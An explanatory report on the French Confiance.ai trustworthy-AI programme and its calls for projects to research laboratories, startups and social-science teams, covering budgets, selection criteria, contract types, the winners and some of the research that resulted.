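# Confiance.ai's calls for projects to research laboratories, startups and small firms

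## The Confiance.ai programme and why it opened calls to outsiders

Confiance.ai was a French research and development programme that ran from January 2021 to late 2024. Nine large companies and four research bodies founded it to develop methods and software tools for trustworthy AI, meaning AI that an engineer can justify putting into a car, an aircraft or a production line. The founders used three open calls between December 2020 and April 2022 to bring in research laboratories, then startups and small firms, and finally scholars from the humanities and social sciences.

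### The Grand Défi and the thirteen founders

A Grand Défi ("grand challenge") is a French public investment programme that aims at breakthrough technologies with large social and economic effects. The state's Innovation Council chose two on AI at its first meeting in July 2018, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court. One concerned medical diagnosis. The other, called "the Grand Défi" from here on, concerned how to secure and certify systems that use AI and make them reliable. Julien Chiaroni directed it from the Secretariat-General for Investment, an office under the prime minister.

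Confiance.ai was the technological pillar of the Grand Défi, which also had a pillar for standards and one for evaluating applications. According to the auditors, the Grand Défi also paid for Prissma, a platform for research on the safety of autonomous vehicles, and a standards strategy under Afnor, the French standards body.

The partners introduced themselves to the public on 1 July 2021 in a press release, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021). The companies were Air Liquide (industrial gases), Airbus, Atos (computing services), Naval Group (warships), Renault, Safran (aircraft engines), Sopra Steria (IT consulting), Thales (defence and aerospace electronics) and Valeo (car parts). The research bodies were the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energies commission; Inria, the national institute for computer science; and two technological research institutes, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX.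 SystemX set up and ran the programme. The first call, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* (2020), had listed fourteen members, these thirteen and the electricity company EDF.

Industrial companies set the programme's direction. Six of the nine had signed a manifesto on AI for industry in July 2019, and the partners spent nine months working out a common roadmap. They put the workforce at more than 300 full-time equivalents, at two sites in Saclay and Toulouse.

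### What "trustworthy AI for critical systems" meant

The founders considered a product or service critical if its accidents, breakdowns or errors could seriously harm people or property. The programme's leaders used a wider definition at a workshop the following year. SafeAI's *Confiance.ai* (2022), the page for their session, covers life-critical, mission-critical and business-critical systems. This definition fits the programme's work better, since some of the problems the companies supplied were about factory quality control.

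Chiaroni, in *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle* (2021), explained why AI-based systems needed new engineering. A bad decision by an autonomous car can cause a serious accident, so the stakes are much higher than for a film recommendation. Engineers have long known how to work on the safety of ordinary software, but with deep learning, the user generally does not know how the system works and the designer does not know how to guarantee that it works properly. Checking the algorithm alone is not enough, because a learned model also depends heavily on its data and runs on particular electronics, and its surroundings may change over the life of the product. Chiaroni therefore wanted assurance for the whole system, from the data to the hardware, with enough evidence from the design process to reduce testing before certification. Some of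 the tests could be run in simulation, but the simulator would also have to be qualified.

Confiance.ai's leaders chose the word "trust" to stay open to every factor that might matter, but in the first phases it could be read as "safe", according to *The wall of safety for AI* (Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier, 2022). Bertrand Braunschweig was the programme's scientific coordinator, Rodolphe Gelin came from Renault and François Terrier from the CEA. They described trust as having technological factors, such as robustness to disturbances, and sociological ones, such as a label from a third party. Most of the programme's activity went to the technological factors.

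Renault, for example, had a neural network that inspected images of welds on car chassis and classified them very well, but the factory's quality managers still did not trust it. The programme had to build arguments that would persuade them. Its engineers added blur, dead pixels and changes of brightness to the images and measured how accuracy fell, then applied explanation methods that highlight the parts of a picture behind a decision. Only Renault could tell them which disturbances were realistic and how large they should be. Confiance.ai called an industrial problem of this kind, with its data, a use case, and use cases were also what the founders had to offer outsiders.

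Confiance.ai planned to start with the easier cases. *An engineering platform for trustworthy AI* (2022), a slide presentation of the programme, sets out a roadmap from data-driven AI at low criticality to hybrid AI at high criticality by 2024. Hybrid AI combines learned models with explicit knowledge.

### The money

Confiance.ai had a budget of €45 million over four years. At the launch in July 2021, the transport minister, Jean-Baptiste Djebbari, put the state's contribution at €30 million, from the Programme d'investissements d'avenir, a long-running state investment programme. The partners gave the same figure that December in *Confiance.ai dévoile les 12 start-up et PME innovantes lauréates de son appel* (2021), their announcement of the winning companies. That leaves about €15 million as the partners' contribution.

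The December 2020 call text instead describes €30 million as the funding for the whole Grand Défi, with contributions from companies and institutions on top. If that were right, Confiance.ai would have had to share the €30 million with Prissma and the standards work.

The later statements are more likely to be correct. Both tie the €30 million to Confiance.ai by name, and the Grand Défi also paid for other things, so its total was probably higher. The call appears to give the programme's figure for the larger effort. This isn't certain, because the Cour des comptes found that tracking of money and results for the AI challenges became patchy after their coordinators left, and it names a different source for the money, the Fund for Innovation and Industry.

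According to the call, up to 20% of the programme's budget was for academic contributions. That is at most €9 million of the €45 million, though the wording leaves open whether work by the CEA and Inria counted towards it.

### Seven projects and three themes

The founders divided the work into seven projects, two in support and five in development, and invited outside proposals on all of them. The support projects come first in this list:

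1. Integration and use cases: a common base for the other projects' tools, and the industrial problems for testing them.
2. Processes, methodologies and tools: a revision of algorithm, software and system engineering to meet the demands of trustworthy AI.
3. Characterisation and qualification: ways to measure robustness, quality and explainability, and to detect abnormal data while a system runs.
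4. Design: methods for building learned and knowledge-based AI so that grounds for trust come with the construction.
5. Data and knowledge engineering: annotation, augmentation and visualisation of data, and checks on how well they cover the conditions of use.
6. Integration, verification, validation and qualification: a path towards certification, with requirements that rise with criticality.
7. Embedded AI: trustworthy operation within limits of size, weight, energy and response time.

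The calls used a different division, with the same three themes each time. The partners used these themes to group their scientific barriers ("verrous" in French), which are the unsolved research problems that block industrial use.

The theme of trust and system engineering with AI components covered building components, qualifying them and embedding them in constrained hardware. One challenge was building a component that detects when it has left its normal operating range. Braunschweig and colleagues said this requires as formal a definition as possible of the conditions the system is designed for, an alert when it nears the limits of those conditions, and a mechanism that stops it once it exceeds them.

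On trust and training data, the partners wanted ways to measure whether a dataset represents the conditions of use, to find biases that lead to bad decisions, and to detect when operational data drift from the training data. They also wanted simulated training data that obey the laws of physics or reflect realistic behaviour.

The topic of trust and human interaction concerned users, who have to accept a system and rely on it to the right degree, and designers and certifiers, who need explanations of models whose workings they cannot inspect directly. These explanations have to suit the person receiving them.

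The annex to the December 2020 call covers some themes in much more detail than others, with ten barriers under system engineering, eleven under data and five under human interaction. The partners presented the list as incomplete and welcomed any relevant proposal. By early 2022 they had more than forty detailed challenges, and the list was still changing.

### What a call for expressions of interest is

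In a call for expressions of interest (*appel à manifestation d'intérêt*, or AMI), the organisers openly invite short proposals, pick partners from them, and then settle the work with those partners. The answer form for the first Confiance.ai call, *Manifestation d'intérêt* (2020), allowed three pages under four headings: the team, the scientific content, the kind of collaboration the team wanted, and a rough budget and duration. Industrial partners and the chosen laboratories were then to meet in workshops to fit the proposals to the use cases and define thesis topics. A laboratory could also reply without a proposal, just to hear about results.

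In an ordinary grant competition, applicants work out the project before applying. The national research agency's 2024 competition on AI topics, ANR's *Thématiques Spécifiques en Intelligence Artificielle* (2024), is typical. Applicants had to submit all their documents by 26 April. Evaluation and selection were scheduled to take two months, with results in July and projects starting in September. The schedule had no stage for the funder and winners to redesign the work together.

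The looser procedure suited Confiance.ai because a laboratory could hardly write a detailed plan around a company's images or sensor data before seeing them, and companies were wary of showing them. Braunschweig and colleagues noted that it was sometimes difficult to share data without giving away intellectual property or confidential information. However, applicants could win a place without yet knowing exactly what they would work on.

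The French label "AMI" does not guarantee a light procedure, however. ANR's *IA Cluster* (2024) describes another AMI, for university AI centres, in which an international committee judged full applications. For anyone who wants to copy the Confiance.ai model, the steps of the procedure are therefore a better guide than its name.

Writing about the national AI research strategy as a whole, the Cour des comptes criticised the state for repeatedly issuing calls for short-lived funding, because this risks fragmenting research and working against longer-term structures. Confiance.ai's calls were also for temporary work, but the winners joined projects that already had a common plan, which should have reduced the fragmentation.

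### Why the founders looked outside

In the first call, the founders said they wanted academic laboratories to help resolve scientific barriers, although they already had large engineering departments and included two of France's main public research organisations. Early results partly support this reason. Braunschweig and colleagues reported that the programme had analysed and tested a dozen existing explanation methods and tools, and that none fully solved the problem. In this area at least, more research was needed because buying or integrating existing tools would not have been enough.

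The partners opened calls to startups and small firms because they thought some of these companies' existing technologies could help with the programme's technological barriers. In return, the firms would get money and a chance to test their products on critical use cases. ActuIA (2021), a French AI news site, listed the possible applications, ranging from image and voice recognition to process supervision and integration on embedded hardware.

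ActuIA reported that the call to the humanities and social sciences sought studies of how designers, users and customers would take up trustworthy AI, to complement the technical work. The programme's definition of trust had left this question open. Robustness tests could not answer it, and the founders were mostly engineering organisations.

The calls also had a political side. When the partners announced the winning companies in December 2021, Mohammed Sijelmassi of Sopra Steria praised an ecosystem of more than 40 partners and spoke of making France a leader in trustworthy AI. Paul-François Fournier of Bpifrance, the public investment bank, spoke of digital sovereignty. Such language is normal in press releases and gives little evidence of which skills were missing. But a programme with national ambitions had a reason to want many members, apart from what each could contribute.

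Opening the programme to outsiders was part of its design from early on. Paul Labrogère, the head of SystemX, said that the startups' arrival followed the roadmap the partners had set themselves. SystemX had already paired startups with large companies in an earlier scheme. The first call opened on 10 December 2020, weeks before the programme began in January 2021.

ActuIA put the number of laboratories that joined after that first call at eleven, without saying how many had applied. In December 2021 the partners were also considering a second call to companies. The three documented calls are these:

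| Opening date | Audience | Applicants | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2020 | Academic laboratories | Unknown | 11 laboratories |
| 1 July 2021 | Startups and small firms | 44 | 12 companies |
| April 2022 | Humanities and social sciences laboratories | 11 proposals | 4 proposals |

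## How laboratories applied, were chosen and were paid

Laboratories had a little over six weeks, including the Christmas holidays, to answer the scientific call, which opened on 10 December 2020 and closed at noon on 25 January 2021. An open online information meeting took place on 5 January, twenty days before the deadline. *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* required teams to send their three-page applications directly to Braunschweig, the scientific coordinator.

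### How the partners chose

Braunschweig led a pre-selection committee of representatives from the programme's partners. The committee had three criteria: the quality of the team, the scientific interest of the proposal and its relevance to the programme, and the budget requested. The programme then chose on the committee's advice.

The call text gives no weights for the criteria and no price range. Applicants also had to estimate a cost before they knew which use case they would work on, so their budgets could only be rough. The budgets probably did little more than help the committee spot proposals of an unrealistic size.

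All the judges came from the partners. The companies among them could judge relevance, since they knew best what their engineers needed. But the CEA and Inria were also partners, with research teams in the same fields, and one of the winners was an Inria team. The call has no rule on conflicts of interest.

After the committee made its choice, workshops with the companies were due in the first quarter of 2021. Work could start from the third quarter, and theses at the beginning of the academic year. A French doctorate usually takes three years and the programme was due to end in late 2024, so a student would need to start by autumn 2021 to finish in time.

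### Four ways to contribute

Applicants chose one or more of four kinds of contribution, each with its own contract and payment:

| Contribution | Work | Researcher's employer | Payment to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off study | A review of the state of the art, or an analysis or implementation of existing research | The laboratory | 100% of marginal cost or 50% of full cost |
| Raising the TRL | Applied work by a postdoc, starting from earlier research | SystemX | 100% of supervision time |
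| Upstream research | A thesis or postdoc on a scientific barrier | SystemX | 100% of supervision time |
| Other | Proposed by the applicant | Open | Open |

TRL stands for technology readiness level, a scale from 1 to 9 that says how close a technology is to operational use.

For a one-off study, the laboratory signed a service contract and used its own staff. The type of laboratory determined which of the two rates applied. Marginal cost usually means the extra money a laboratory spends because of a project, such as a temporary engineer's pay. Full cost adds the time of permanent staff and a share of overheads. Suppose a study needs €40,000 of extra spending and €80,000 of permanent staff time and overheads. A laboratory on the marginal rate would receive €40,000, and one on the full-cost rate would receive €60,000, half of the €120,000 full cost, so both would bear part of the cost themselves.

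For theses and postdocs, SystemX hired the researcher and paid the salary. The laboratory received money only for the hours its academics spent on supervision. For upstream research, the laboratory could second the supervisor to SystemX instead of signing a supervision contract.

Employing the doctoral students at SystemX, which ran the programme, should have made it easier to share confidential industrial data with them and keep their research close to a use case. The laboratory didn't have to recruit the student or manage the contract, and it gained a co-supervised researcher, a real industrial problem and probably some publications.

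The arrangement was less attractive to a laboratory that needed money to build up its own team. The payment covered the time its academics actually gave, while the researcher's salary, by far the larger sum, never passed through its accounts. The researcher's job was also tied to SystemX, so the laboratory had no guarantee of keeping the expertise afterwards. The call does not set out who would own the results or how soon a team could publish, and anyone copying this model would want to settle both early.

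### The 20% ceiling

The 20% ceiling on academic contributions is €9 million if it applies to the programme's full budget, or €6 million if it applies only to the state's share. Neither figure shows what the laboratories received or what the programme spent on them.

Both figures are high for the number of people involved. The programme reported thirteen theses and postdocs in October 2021, so the ceiling comes to about €690,000 per position on the larger basis and €460,000 on the smaller one. A doctoral student's salary in France for three years costs much less than either, even with paid supervision. The programme therefore either spent well below its ceiling on these positions or also counted other academic work under it, perhaps including that of the CEA and Inria.

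### What the annex asked for

Several of the barriers in the annex concerned moving a model from a developer's computer to a small chip in a vehicle. Companies wanted ways to guarantee that the embedded model still matches the one engineers tested, estimate its running time and energy use from its parameters and the target hardware, and find out how a hardware fault changes its behaviour.

Other items were more theoretical. One was to guarantee mathematically that a neural network stays robust when someone misuses it. Another was to find out how to qualify a system built on a network pre-trained by others, when the company may know little about the training data. The partners also wanted methods for writing a functional specification as a dataset, since a learned component has no line-by-line specification to check it against.

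The items on users were much vaguer. They consisted of a "methodology" to take account of trust in the relation between people and systems, and another for users' acceptance. A computer science laboratory would have had trouble turning either into a thesis, which may be one reason the programme later made a separate call to the humanities and social sciences.

### The eleven laboratories

The programme named its winners on 6 October 2021 in a press release, *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021):

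- in Toulouse, the Institut de mathématiques de Toulouse, with the AI institute ANITI, and the computer science laboratory IRIT;
- in northern France, CRIL at the Université d'Artois, CRIStAL under the national research centre CNRS, and a joint entry from LAMIH in Valenciennes and CRIStAL at the Université de Lille;
- in and around Paris, LIP6 at Sorbonne Université, U2IS at the engineering school ENSTA Paris, and LITEM, a management and innovation laboratory of the Institut Mines-Télécom;
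- LITIS at INSA Rouen, an engineering school;
- ONERA, the national aerospace research centre;
- Kairos, an Inria team.

The eleven entries cover fewer than eleven laboratories, because CRIStAL appears twice. Kairos, an Inria team, was not an outsider in the usual sense, because Inria had helped found the programme.

The announcement does not include the number of applications, so readers cannot work out a success rate from it or tell how competitive the selection of the eleven winners was. The programme gave the number of applicants for both of its later calls.

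According to the same release, the laboratories would contribute mostly through doctoral work, and the programme already had nine theses and four postdocs. A year later, ActuIA reported eight theses and four postdocs, perhaps because a student had left, a planned thesis had never started, or one of the counts was wrong. ActuIA wrongly attributed the laboratories' arrival to the social science call of 2022, which opened six months after the programme had announced them.

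The programme included the doctoral students in its public events. The agenda in *Confiance.ai Days* (2022), from CEA-List, the CEA's institute for digital systems, lists 45 minutes of short talks by doctoral students and poster presenters, on the same afternoon as the results of the seven projects.

### Research from U2IS and ONERA

The October 2021 announcement did not match the laboratories to topics, but publications allow a match for U2IS and, with less certainty, for ONERA.

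The U2IS work addressed the annex's request for AI components that monitor themselves. In the slides for their conference talk, *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction* (2023), Abdelmouaiz Tebjou, Goran Frehse and Faicel Chamroukhi said they aimed to detect in real time when a deployed AI component departs from expected or safe behaviour. To do this, a monitor needs an envelope of the states the system could plausibly reach next. A prediction outside that envelope means that something is wrong.

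Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi (2023), in *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions*, built such an envelope from simulations alone. They simulated the system from many random starting points and put $N$ of the end points aside. From the rest they computed a matrix $\hat{M}_d$ that describes the shape of the cloud of points with polynomials up to degree $d$. Each point $x$ then gets a score,

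$$s(x) = v_d(x)^\top \hat{M}_d^{-1} v_d(x),$$

where $v_d(x)$ is the list of all products of the coordinates of $x$ up to degree $d$. The score is low where simulated points are dense and high far away from them. The team took the highest score among the $N$ reserved points as a threshold, and the envelope is every point that scores no higher.

The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold using reserved data. With confidence $1-\delta$, the envelope misses at most a share $\varepsilon = 1-\delta^{1/N}$ of the states, weighted by how likely they are. With 2,000 reserved points and 99% confidence, that share is about 0.2%, whatever the number of dimensions or the degree of the polynomial. The team checked the result by running a smaller version, with 200 reserved points, a thousand times. The error exceeded 2% in only six runs.

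The guarantee limits only what the envelope leaves out, so the envelope could still be too large and miss many faults. In the team's two-dimensional example, the false-positive rate fell from 49.5% at degree 6 to 7.2% at degree 18. The local outlier factor, a standard method for finding outliers, had a lower rate of 3.4%, but it performed worse than the team's method when the training data contained outliers. The team also tested their method on the Duffing oscillator, a textbook model of a vibrating system. Neither test used a company's data, so the method still needed work before Renault or Airbus could install it as a monitor.

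Tebjou and colleagues acknowledged Confiance.ai, and the slides list their affiliations as SystemX and ENSTA Paris. We would expect both from the call's funding model, though it is unclear from the paper whether the work came from a thesis or a postdoc.

The ONERA case also fits the model, but the link to the programme is indirect. Stéphane Herbin of ONERA and Faouzi Adjed of SystemX supervised Adrien Le Coz's thesis at Université Paris-Saclay on how to define the conditions under which an image classifier is reliable. The first publication from the thesis appeared in 2022, which is consistent with a start in autumn 2021. The thesis also closely matches the annex. Le Coz used image generators to produce examples on which a classifier fails, and looked for ways to let a classifier abstain when its prediction is uncertain.

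The latter requires a classifier whose stated confidence is accurate, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed's *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) presents a simple way to improve the stated confidence of classifiers that choose among hundreds or thousands of categories. Several common methods correct the confidence for one category at a time. With 1,000 categories, each correction then has only one relevant example for every 999 others. The team replaced these separate corrections with a single one, based on whether the classifier's top answer is right. For a classifier with 80% accuracy and 25,000 calibration images, this gives 20,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples, which is much easier to learn from.

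Before correction, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 15.3% for one family of networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Histogram binning, an ordinary correction method, reduced the gap to 7.5%, or to 0.55% with the team's change. I-Max, an existing method designed for many categories, reduced it to 1.07%. The change does not alter the classifier's answers, so an engineer can add it to a finished model without repeating the accuracy tests. It does not ensure that confidence is accurate for each category, which could matter where one rare type of defect is much more dangerous than the others.

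The paper's acknowledgements mention SystemX and the state investment plan France 2030, but not Confiance.ai. The thesis was very probably part of the programme, given its supervisors, dates and topic.

*An engineering platform for trustworthy AI* lists Pol Labarbarie as a SystemX speaker on randomised smoothing, a technique for making classifiers provably robust to small disturbances. Two years later, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, again including Herbin, designed printed patches that mislead image classifiers (*Optimal Transport Based Adversarial Patch to Leverage Large Scale Attack Transferability*, 2024). The patches also worked in physical tests on systems whose details the attacker did not know, which is a useful warning for companies that assume secrecy will protect their models.

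### The call to the humanities and social sciences

The call to the humanities and social sciences (SHS, from the French initials) opened in April 2022. The programme paid for all of the winners' work, according to ActuIA.

The selection was more thorough this time. The committee that judged the eleven proposals included two people from outside the programme. It held seven hearings and recommended four proposals, and the programme's steering committee accepted all four. The outside members and the hearings made up for some weaknesses of the first procedure. They were probably also necessary, because a committee of engineers would have struggled to rank a proposal in law against one in ethics.

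Most teams were to start in September 2022 on use cases from the industrial partners and deliver recommendations in early 2023, a much shorter period than a thesis takes. ActuIA reported that some projects might then lead to theses or postdocs. Theses were unlikely, however, because a doctorate started after the recommendations would have run until about 2026, long after the programme ended, and would have needed another source of funding to finish.

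The programme doesn't seem to have counted all of these teams as partners. CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* (2024) reported 17 academic partners, including four founders. The other thirteen are too few to include both the laboratories from the first call and all the institutions behind the SHS projects.

Three of the four winning projects dealt with ethics and law:

- Enrico Panaï of the business school EM Lyon and Laurence Devillers of LISN, a CNRS computer science laboratory, proposed to map the "moral situation" in the use cases. They would mark out the space in which people and machines act and place each moral question at its proper level, such as the individual, the organisation or the interface between person and machine.
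- Marion Ho-Dac of CDEP, a law research centre at the Université d'Artois, and colleagues worked with the AITI Institute on how to design AI systems that respect European Union values from the start. Their sources were the values in Article 2 of the EU Treaty, the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the law of the European judicial area.
- Arnaud Latil and colleagues at SCAI, Sorbonne's AI centre, chose to study interfaces, and in particular how the legal messages that producers show to users affect trust.

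The other winner, Benoit Leblanc of the cognitive engineering school ENSC, proposed with ONERA and the Cognition Institute to test experimentally how users come to trust an AI system. The project led to a paper with almost the same title, *Expérimentation de la confiance d'un utilisateur de système d'IA* (Maille, Amokrane-ferka and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from a problem in car factories, where AI checks photographs of welds, paint and cable sheaths. Early feedback suggested that operators gradually turn away from such a system if it raises too many false alarms or misses defects.

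The team reduced this to a task that anyone could learn. They asked 32 students and doctoral students to sort about a hundred noisy images per session as either the letter O or the digit 0. A simulated AI had already sorted about 80 of them. The participants could check its work and had to sort the remaining 20 themselves, in at most three minutes. For some the AI made no mistakes, and for others it got 10% to 30% of the images wrong, but nobody was told which version they had. Each person did two blocks of three sessions, and for half the participants the AI's reliability changed between the blocks without warning.

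Participants with the unreliable AI trusted it less, spent longer checking it and asked more strongly for someone to retrain it. They coped by taking longer, and their own sorting didn't get worse. They reported more time pressure but not a heavier workload overall.

People who had worked with the unreliable AI in an earlier block remained more suspicious of a reliable one than those who had worked with a reliable one throughout. Earlier good experience made no significant difference to how people rated an unreliable AI. Maille and colleagues took these less expected results to suggest that trust is harder to gain than to lose.

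The evidence for that is thin. Each comparison involved two groups of only eight people, so a real effect of earlier good experience could easily have gone undetected. The team also reported a p-value of 0.01 for participants' sense that the work was their own, and confusingly described this result as barely a trend, although their threshold for significance was 0.05.

There is better evidence that people adapt to an unreliable AI by checking it more, but this may not hold on a production line, where inspectors often lack the time the students had for extra checks. The team expected people to tolerate errors less when time is short, and proposed repeating the experiment with less time or more errors until people stop using the AI.

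## How startups and small firms applied, were chosen and were paid

The partners opened their call to companies on 1 July 2021, the day they presented the programme to the public, and closed it at noon on 3 September. Winners would receive funding, access to the use cases and a place in one or more of the seven projects.

### The timetable

Startups and small firms had nine weeks to apply, compared with a little over six for the laboratories, though their period included August, when many French businesses close. The partners scheduled an online information meeting for the morning of 9 July. Firms that attended had eight weeks left to write their applications, while the laboratories had less than three weeks after their own meeting. The extra time probably helped small companies most, since they must decide whether a bid is worth taking someone off paid work.

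ActuIA included natural language processing and time-series analysis among the possible subjects, but most of the programme's first industrial problems involved images. *"Confiance.ai" programme* lists six of them: understanding a scene from a camera, inspecting welds, interpreting aerial photographs, visual checks in factories, forecasting demand for liquid air, and collision avoidance for drones. A firm that specialised in speech or text had fewer obvious problems to work on.

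The partners planned for the winners to start work in the last quarter of 2021. On 6 October they still expected this, and said that about a dozen firms would join. They announced the winners on 16 December, fifteen weeks after the deadline, with a start in January 2022. The delay hardly mattered to a programme that ran until late 2024, but it could have been awkward for a small company that had kept an engineer free for October. The forecast of a dozen firms was exactly right, which suggests that by 6 October the partners had already decided roughly how many places to offer or had almost finished choosing.

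The partners also planned a hackathon, a short, intensive programming event, for the first quarter of 2022. It was to cover a set of technological challenges and be open to the winning firms. It is unclear whether it took place. ActuIA's long review of the programme in October 2022 covers that year's software and its first deployments but does not mention a hackathon.

A later contest is easy to confuse with the programme's own calls. IRT SystemX's *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge Confiance.ai* (2025) invited startups, academics and students to judge the quality of welds from photographs taken on car production lines, for prizes worth €8,000 in total. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation sponsored the contest, which began in March 2025, after the programme had ended.

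### Six criteria

A committee of representatives from the partners chose the twelve winners from 44 candidates. According to *Confiance.ai dévoile les 12 start-up et PME innovantes lauréates*, it had six criteria:

- the quality of the offer
- the interest of the proposal
- its relevance to the programme's objectives
- the constraints on implementing it
- the resources committed
- the funding requested

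The scientific call had only three criteria, but one combined scientific interest with relevance, so the two lists are more similar than they first appear. When choosing firms, the committee judged an offer instead of a team, which makes sense because most firms already had a product, while a laboratory was proposing research it had not yet done.

The constraints on implementation and the resources committed were new. The partners did not publish definitions of either, but the purpose of both is fairly clear.

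Implementation constraints probably concerned whether a tool could work inside a large industrial company, with its own hardware, data formats and rules on secrecy. For example, Jacques Yelloz, a chief engineer for AI at Safran Electronics & Defense, told ActuIA that his team had installed the programme's software on one of its own servers. The company's work is sensitive, so it valued being able to use the tools without a public cloud. A startup whose product ran only as an online service would have been little use to Safran.

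The criterion on resources would have tested whether a firm had enough people to do what it promised. A startup with ten employees might offer its best engineer and then need that person for a paying customer. The criterion mattered less in the scientific call, because SystemX itself hired the doctoral students and postdocs. Such a test favours established firms over very new ones, but it didn't exclude new firms completely, since the partners described one of the winners, AIvidence, as a young company.

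The committee accepted 27% of the candidates. The 2024 round of i-Lab, a French national competition for innovative startups, accepted 17% (74 of 440 applications), according to the French government. Confiance.ai was therefore somewhat easier to get into, though the comparison is rough because i-Lab had ten times as many applicants and a different purpose. The partners did not publish the names of the 32 unsuccessful firms or the reasons for rejecting them, so it is impossible to say how strong the competition was.

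### What the money could buy

The twelve firms were to receive €1.2 million in total, an average of €100,000 each. This was 2.7% of the programme's €45 million budget, and less than a seventh of the €9 million cap the partners had set on academic contributions.

The partners did not say how they divided the money, so some firms may have received much more than the average. They called the sum a financial investment but mentioned neither shares nor repayment, so it more likely consisted of grants or service contracts. They had published the contract types and payment rates for laboratories, and a firm deciding whether to apply would want the same information, especially whether it had to match the funding with its own money.

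An experienced AI engineer in France costs an employer very roughly €80,000 to €100,000 a year, including payroll charges and overheads. The average award would have paid for about one engineer for one year, or for a third of an engineer's time if the firm stayed from January 2022 until the end of the programme. That is enough to adapt an existing product to a company's data, test it, fix problems and connect it to the programme's common software. It could also pay for a modest new feature.

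The average Confiance.ai award would not have paid for a new product, and would have been far too little to take software through certification for use in an aircraft. State support for that kind of development is much larger. In the eleventh round of i-Nov, a competition for startups and small firms, the French government awarded €43.4 million to 42 winners, an average of just over €1 million each. The projects i-Nov supports cost between €1 million and €5 million in total, so even the cheapest costs ten times the average Confiance.ai award.

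The amount fits the partners' interest in existing technology. For many of the firms, access to the partners was probably worth more than the money, because a startup can rarely get images from a Renault production line or spend months working with engineers from Airbus and Thales. But that access doesn't help a firm pay salaries unless it later leads to a sale, which is uncertain.

### The twelve firms

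When the partners announced the results, they described each winner in a few lines but did not assign the firms to the call's three themes. The table's grouping by theme is therefore an interpretation, and some firms would fit under two themes.

| Firm | Technology or task | Closest theme |
|---|---|---|
| Cervval | Synthetic datasets that cover rare situations as well as common ones | Training data |
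| Golaem | Digital characters that behave realistically in virtual scenes | Training data |
| OKTAL-SE | Realistic data from simulated optical and radio-frequency sensors | Training data |
| Jolibrain | Conversion of simulated or outside data to suit real conditions | Training data |
| MyDataModels | Very light, interpretable models that learn from small datasets | Training data |
| AzurIA | AI on low-power hardware close to the sensor | System engineering |
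| Datakalab | Faster image processing on embedded hardware | System engineering |
| Kereval | Black-box testing of machine learning systems | System engineering |
| Quantmetry | Measurement of a model's uncertainty | System engineering |
| AIvidence | Explanations of how a model behaves in one region of its data | Human interaction |
| AI Redefined | A platform on which people and AI systems learn together | Human interaction |
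| Simsoft-Industry | A method, built around a voice assistant, for gaining technicians' trust in AI | Human interaction |

The partners gave at least a general idea of the planned work for seven of the twelve firms. For AI Redefined, AzurIA, Cervval, Jolibrain and MyDataModels, they described only the company and its product. They linked only Golaem to a particular use case, in autonomous driving. One would expect this limited detail from a call for expressions of interest.

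More winners worked on synthetic data than on any other topic. OKTAL-SE's sensor simulations closely match the physics-based data requested in *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt*, and Golaem's digital characters match the behavioural data. Cervval addressed the coverage of operating conditions, which is on the same list. Jolibrain worked on the risk, common to all simulated data, that a model trained on them will fail on real images.

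This concentration on simulation probably has two causes. Most of the first use cases involved images, and dangerous or rare situations are expensive to photograph. Small firms could also already sell simulation. OKTAL-SE's software, for example, was in use for developing and evaluating critical detection, guidance and navigation systems. Without a list of the unsuccessful candidates, it is hard to tell whether the committee preferred simulation or received many good proposals on it.

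Two firms, AzurIA and Datakalab, specialised in embedded AI, and a third, MyDataModels, also offered models light enough for sensors. Their descriptions are mainly about efficiency. Datakalab, for example, said its technology cut the computing power a neural network needs by a factor of six on average. None of the descriptions mentions hardware faults or fidelity to the tested model, two topics in the laboratory call that are more closely related to safety than speed is.

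The twelve firms offered little on evaluation, considering that the programme was about trust. Kereval, a software testing laboratory near Rennes, brought a platform that tests a model only through its inputs and outputs, so it works with any type of model. Quantmetry, an AI consultancy in Paris, brought methods for measuring how uncertain a prediction is, including MAPIE, a free software library. None of the twelve offered mathematical guarantees of robustness or a way to qualify systems built on networks that others had trained. Such work may have been too far from the market for a small firm, and the partners had already proposed both topics to the laboratories.

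The three firms concerned with people made very different proposals. AIvidence planned "regional" explanations, which cover more than a single decision but less than the whole model, so that specialists in a field could work on a model with its designers. AI Redefined offered Cogment, an open-source platform for continuous learning between humans and AI systems. Simsoft-Industry, from Labège near Toulouse, proposed using its voice assistant, Spix, to help technicians accept new AI systems at their workstations. Its proposal most closely matches the laboratory call's items on trust and acceptance.

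AI Redefined was based in Montreal, which also made it an odd choice for a programme that promised a "sovereign" French platform. The partners had already said in *Programme « Confiance.ai »* that they were preparing to work with a sister programme in Quebec, so the choice may have been deliberate. Either way, the committee did not treat a French base as essential.

### Judges who might become customers

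The large companies that supplied the use cases also sat on the committee that chose the firms. This has a clear advantage because Renault's engineers, for example, know what a weld inspection system has to do and why earlier tools failed. An independent panel could easily choose impressive technology that no factory would install. A company that has helped to select a tool may also be more willing to spend time testing it.

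But the same companies were possible customers of the firms, so their interests could differ from the programme's. They might prefer a tool that solved one of their immediate problems to one with wider uses, or a supplier they already knew. Some were also possible competitors. Atos, Sopra Steria and Thales sell digital services, so a consultancy such as Quantmetry might hesitate to show them its plans and prices. There is no evidence that any partner abused its position, but these incentives are a greater concern because the state paid two thirds of the programme's budget.

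Other public schemes treat the link between judge and customer as a benefit. Pôle SCS's *Challenges IA AMI Sponsors 3 Cahier des charges* (2021), published by a technology cluster in southern France, describes AI challenges in which startups and small firms have three to twelve months to build a solution to a given problem. One stated aim is to create commercial opportunities for them. The potential sale is therefore explicit, and each firm works on a defined problem from the start. Confiance.ai let firms propose technology for any of its seven projects, which suited tools with several uses but left the eventual buyer much less certain.

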